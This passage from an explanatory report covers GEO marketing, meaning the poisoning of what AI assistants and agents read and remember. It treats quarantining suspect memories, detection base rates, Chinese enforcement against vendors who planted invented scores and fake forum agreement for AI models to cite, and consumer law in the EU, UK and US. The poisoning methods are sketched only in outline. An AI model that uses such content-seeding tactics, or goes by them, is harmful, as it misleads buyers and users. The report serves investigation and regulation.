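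Quarantining suspect memories is usually a better first step than deleting them, because the agent can stop using an entry while the investigator keeps it. Picking out the suspect entries depends on memory provenance. Without it, a company might have to quarantine every entry that mentions Torvik, including a user's own complaint about broken boxes.

A warning to users should describe only the evidence. An investigator can use public material to support the claim "These six pages appear to share one source", but "Torvik runs a fake review campaign" requires proof of who ordered the pages. AI companies may be held liable for false accusations. Belanger (2026), in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*, reports a preliminary German ruling that Google is liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams.

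Base rates matter most when a platform removes accounts. If it removed every account flagged by the detector in the first example, it would delete 999 innocent accounts along with 90 guilty ones. The innocent accounts might include people with a common grievance, such as customers who met in a forum and agreed to write about Torvik's broken boxes. Scala warns against treating such legitimate protest as a threat.

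Scala also recommends judging the strength of the evidence separately from the harm the campaign could do. Even weak evidence of a campaign promoting a dangerous drug may justify urgent monitoring. If the campaign promotes dehumidifiers, recording it may be enough, even when the evidence is strong. A company can count copies of a page only once or quarantine a memory before anyone knows who is responsible, but it should wait for better evidence before making formal accusations or taking legal action.

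### Chinese action against GEO marketing

China took several steps against GEO marketing after the March 2026 television broadcast. In April, its internet regulator started a campaign against AI abuses, with "AI data poisoning" as a named target. According to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million items. These totals also cover unregistered models and missing AI labels, so they don't measure how much poisoning the authorities found.

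The second phase dealt with another 49,000 accounts. The examples in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include accounts that advertised software for running social media profiles with AI, including comments that imitated real people. An operator could use such software to fill a forum with apparent agreement for agents to read.

Local market regulators have also fined individual vendors. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports two fines of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) each. In Shenzhen, a vendor had tested which kinds of content AI models are more likely to use, invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false commercial promotion. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, a vendor had published invented figures about itself on its website, including a 49% market share. The regulator there found that the vendor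 had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products.

The two findings require different evidence. 陈 and 朱 argue that false promotion can be illegal even if no AI system ever cited the content and no consumer believed it. If an assistant recommends the product in some tests and not in others, this may affect the penalty but doesn't decide the case. To prove interference, a regulator needs evidence of the technical method and its effect, because an assistant that cites false information isn't necessarily malfunctioning in the legal sense. The scholars suggest using repeated tests over time, citation records and publication logs. By this reasoning, the Shenzhen finding is easier to support.

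Neither finding seems to have required proof of coordination. A regulator that can show a score is invented doesn't need to show that several accounts worked together to spread it, which avoids much of the statistical difficulty. However, this approach doesn't cover campaigns that consist only of opinions and selected true facts.

Several companies may share responsibility for one campaign. The scholars think a client that orders false claims, or knowingly allows them, should normally bear the main responsibility. A vendor that invents the claims or knowingly helps can also be liable. An AI provider shouldn't be liable just because its assistant cited a false page, but it can't escape all responsibility by calling its technology neutral. 陈 and 朱 want clients and vendors to record what they published, where and when, which would give investigators direct evidence of who ordered what. They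 also warn that false claims can survive in reposts and caches after the original page is gone, as they can in agents' memories.

Vendors have adapted to the scrutiny. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the trade had continued and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Vendors that once offered to make models recommend a product now sold "source management" or "more accurate" brand recognition. They typically showed clients results by asking an assistant about the client's product category before and after the work. Without repeated questions and a control, that test can't distinguish a successful campaign from an answer that happened to change.

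Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China also has voluntary GEO standards covering visibility measurements, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. A company that buys GEO services could write such standards into its contract, though they do little to stop vendors that ignore them.

### Comparable rules in the EU, UK and US

Consumer law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States already covers some of this conduct, although the rules date from when most reviews were written for people.

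The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans fake reviews and forbids businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent. If Torvik ran the six sites itself and presented them as independent, it could have broken this rule even if no agent ever read them. If the marketing firm owned the sites, an investigator would also have to establish what Torvik knew and paid for.

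The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from submitting or commissioning fake consumer reviews, and from promoting a product through paid editorial content without disclosing the payment. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has imposed a similar ban on fake reviews since April 2025, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Both laws protect consumers, so they may not cover a campaign aimed at a manufacturer's purchasing agent, although separate rules on misleading advertising protect business buyers.

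The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to the public, including how inauthentic use of their services contributes to those risks. A large search engine might therefore have to examine networks of paid articles, but the Act doesn't specify how much evidence the company needs before it lowers a page's rank.
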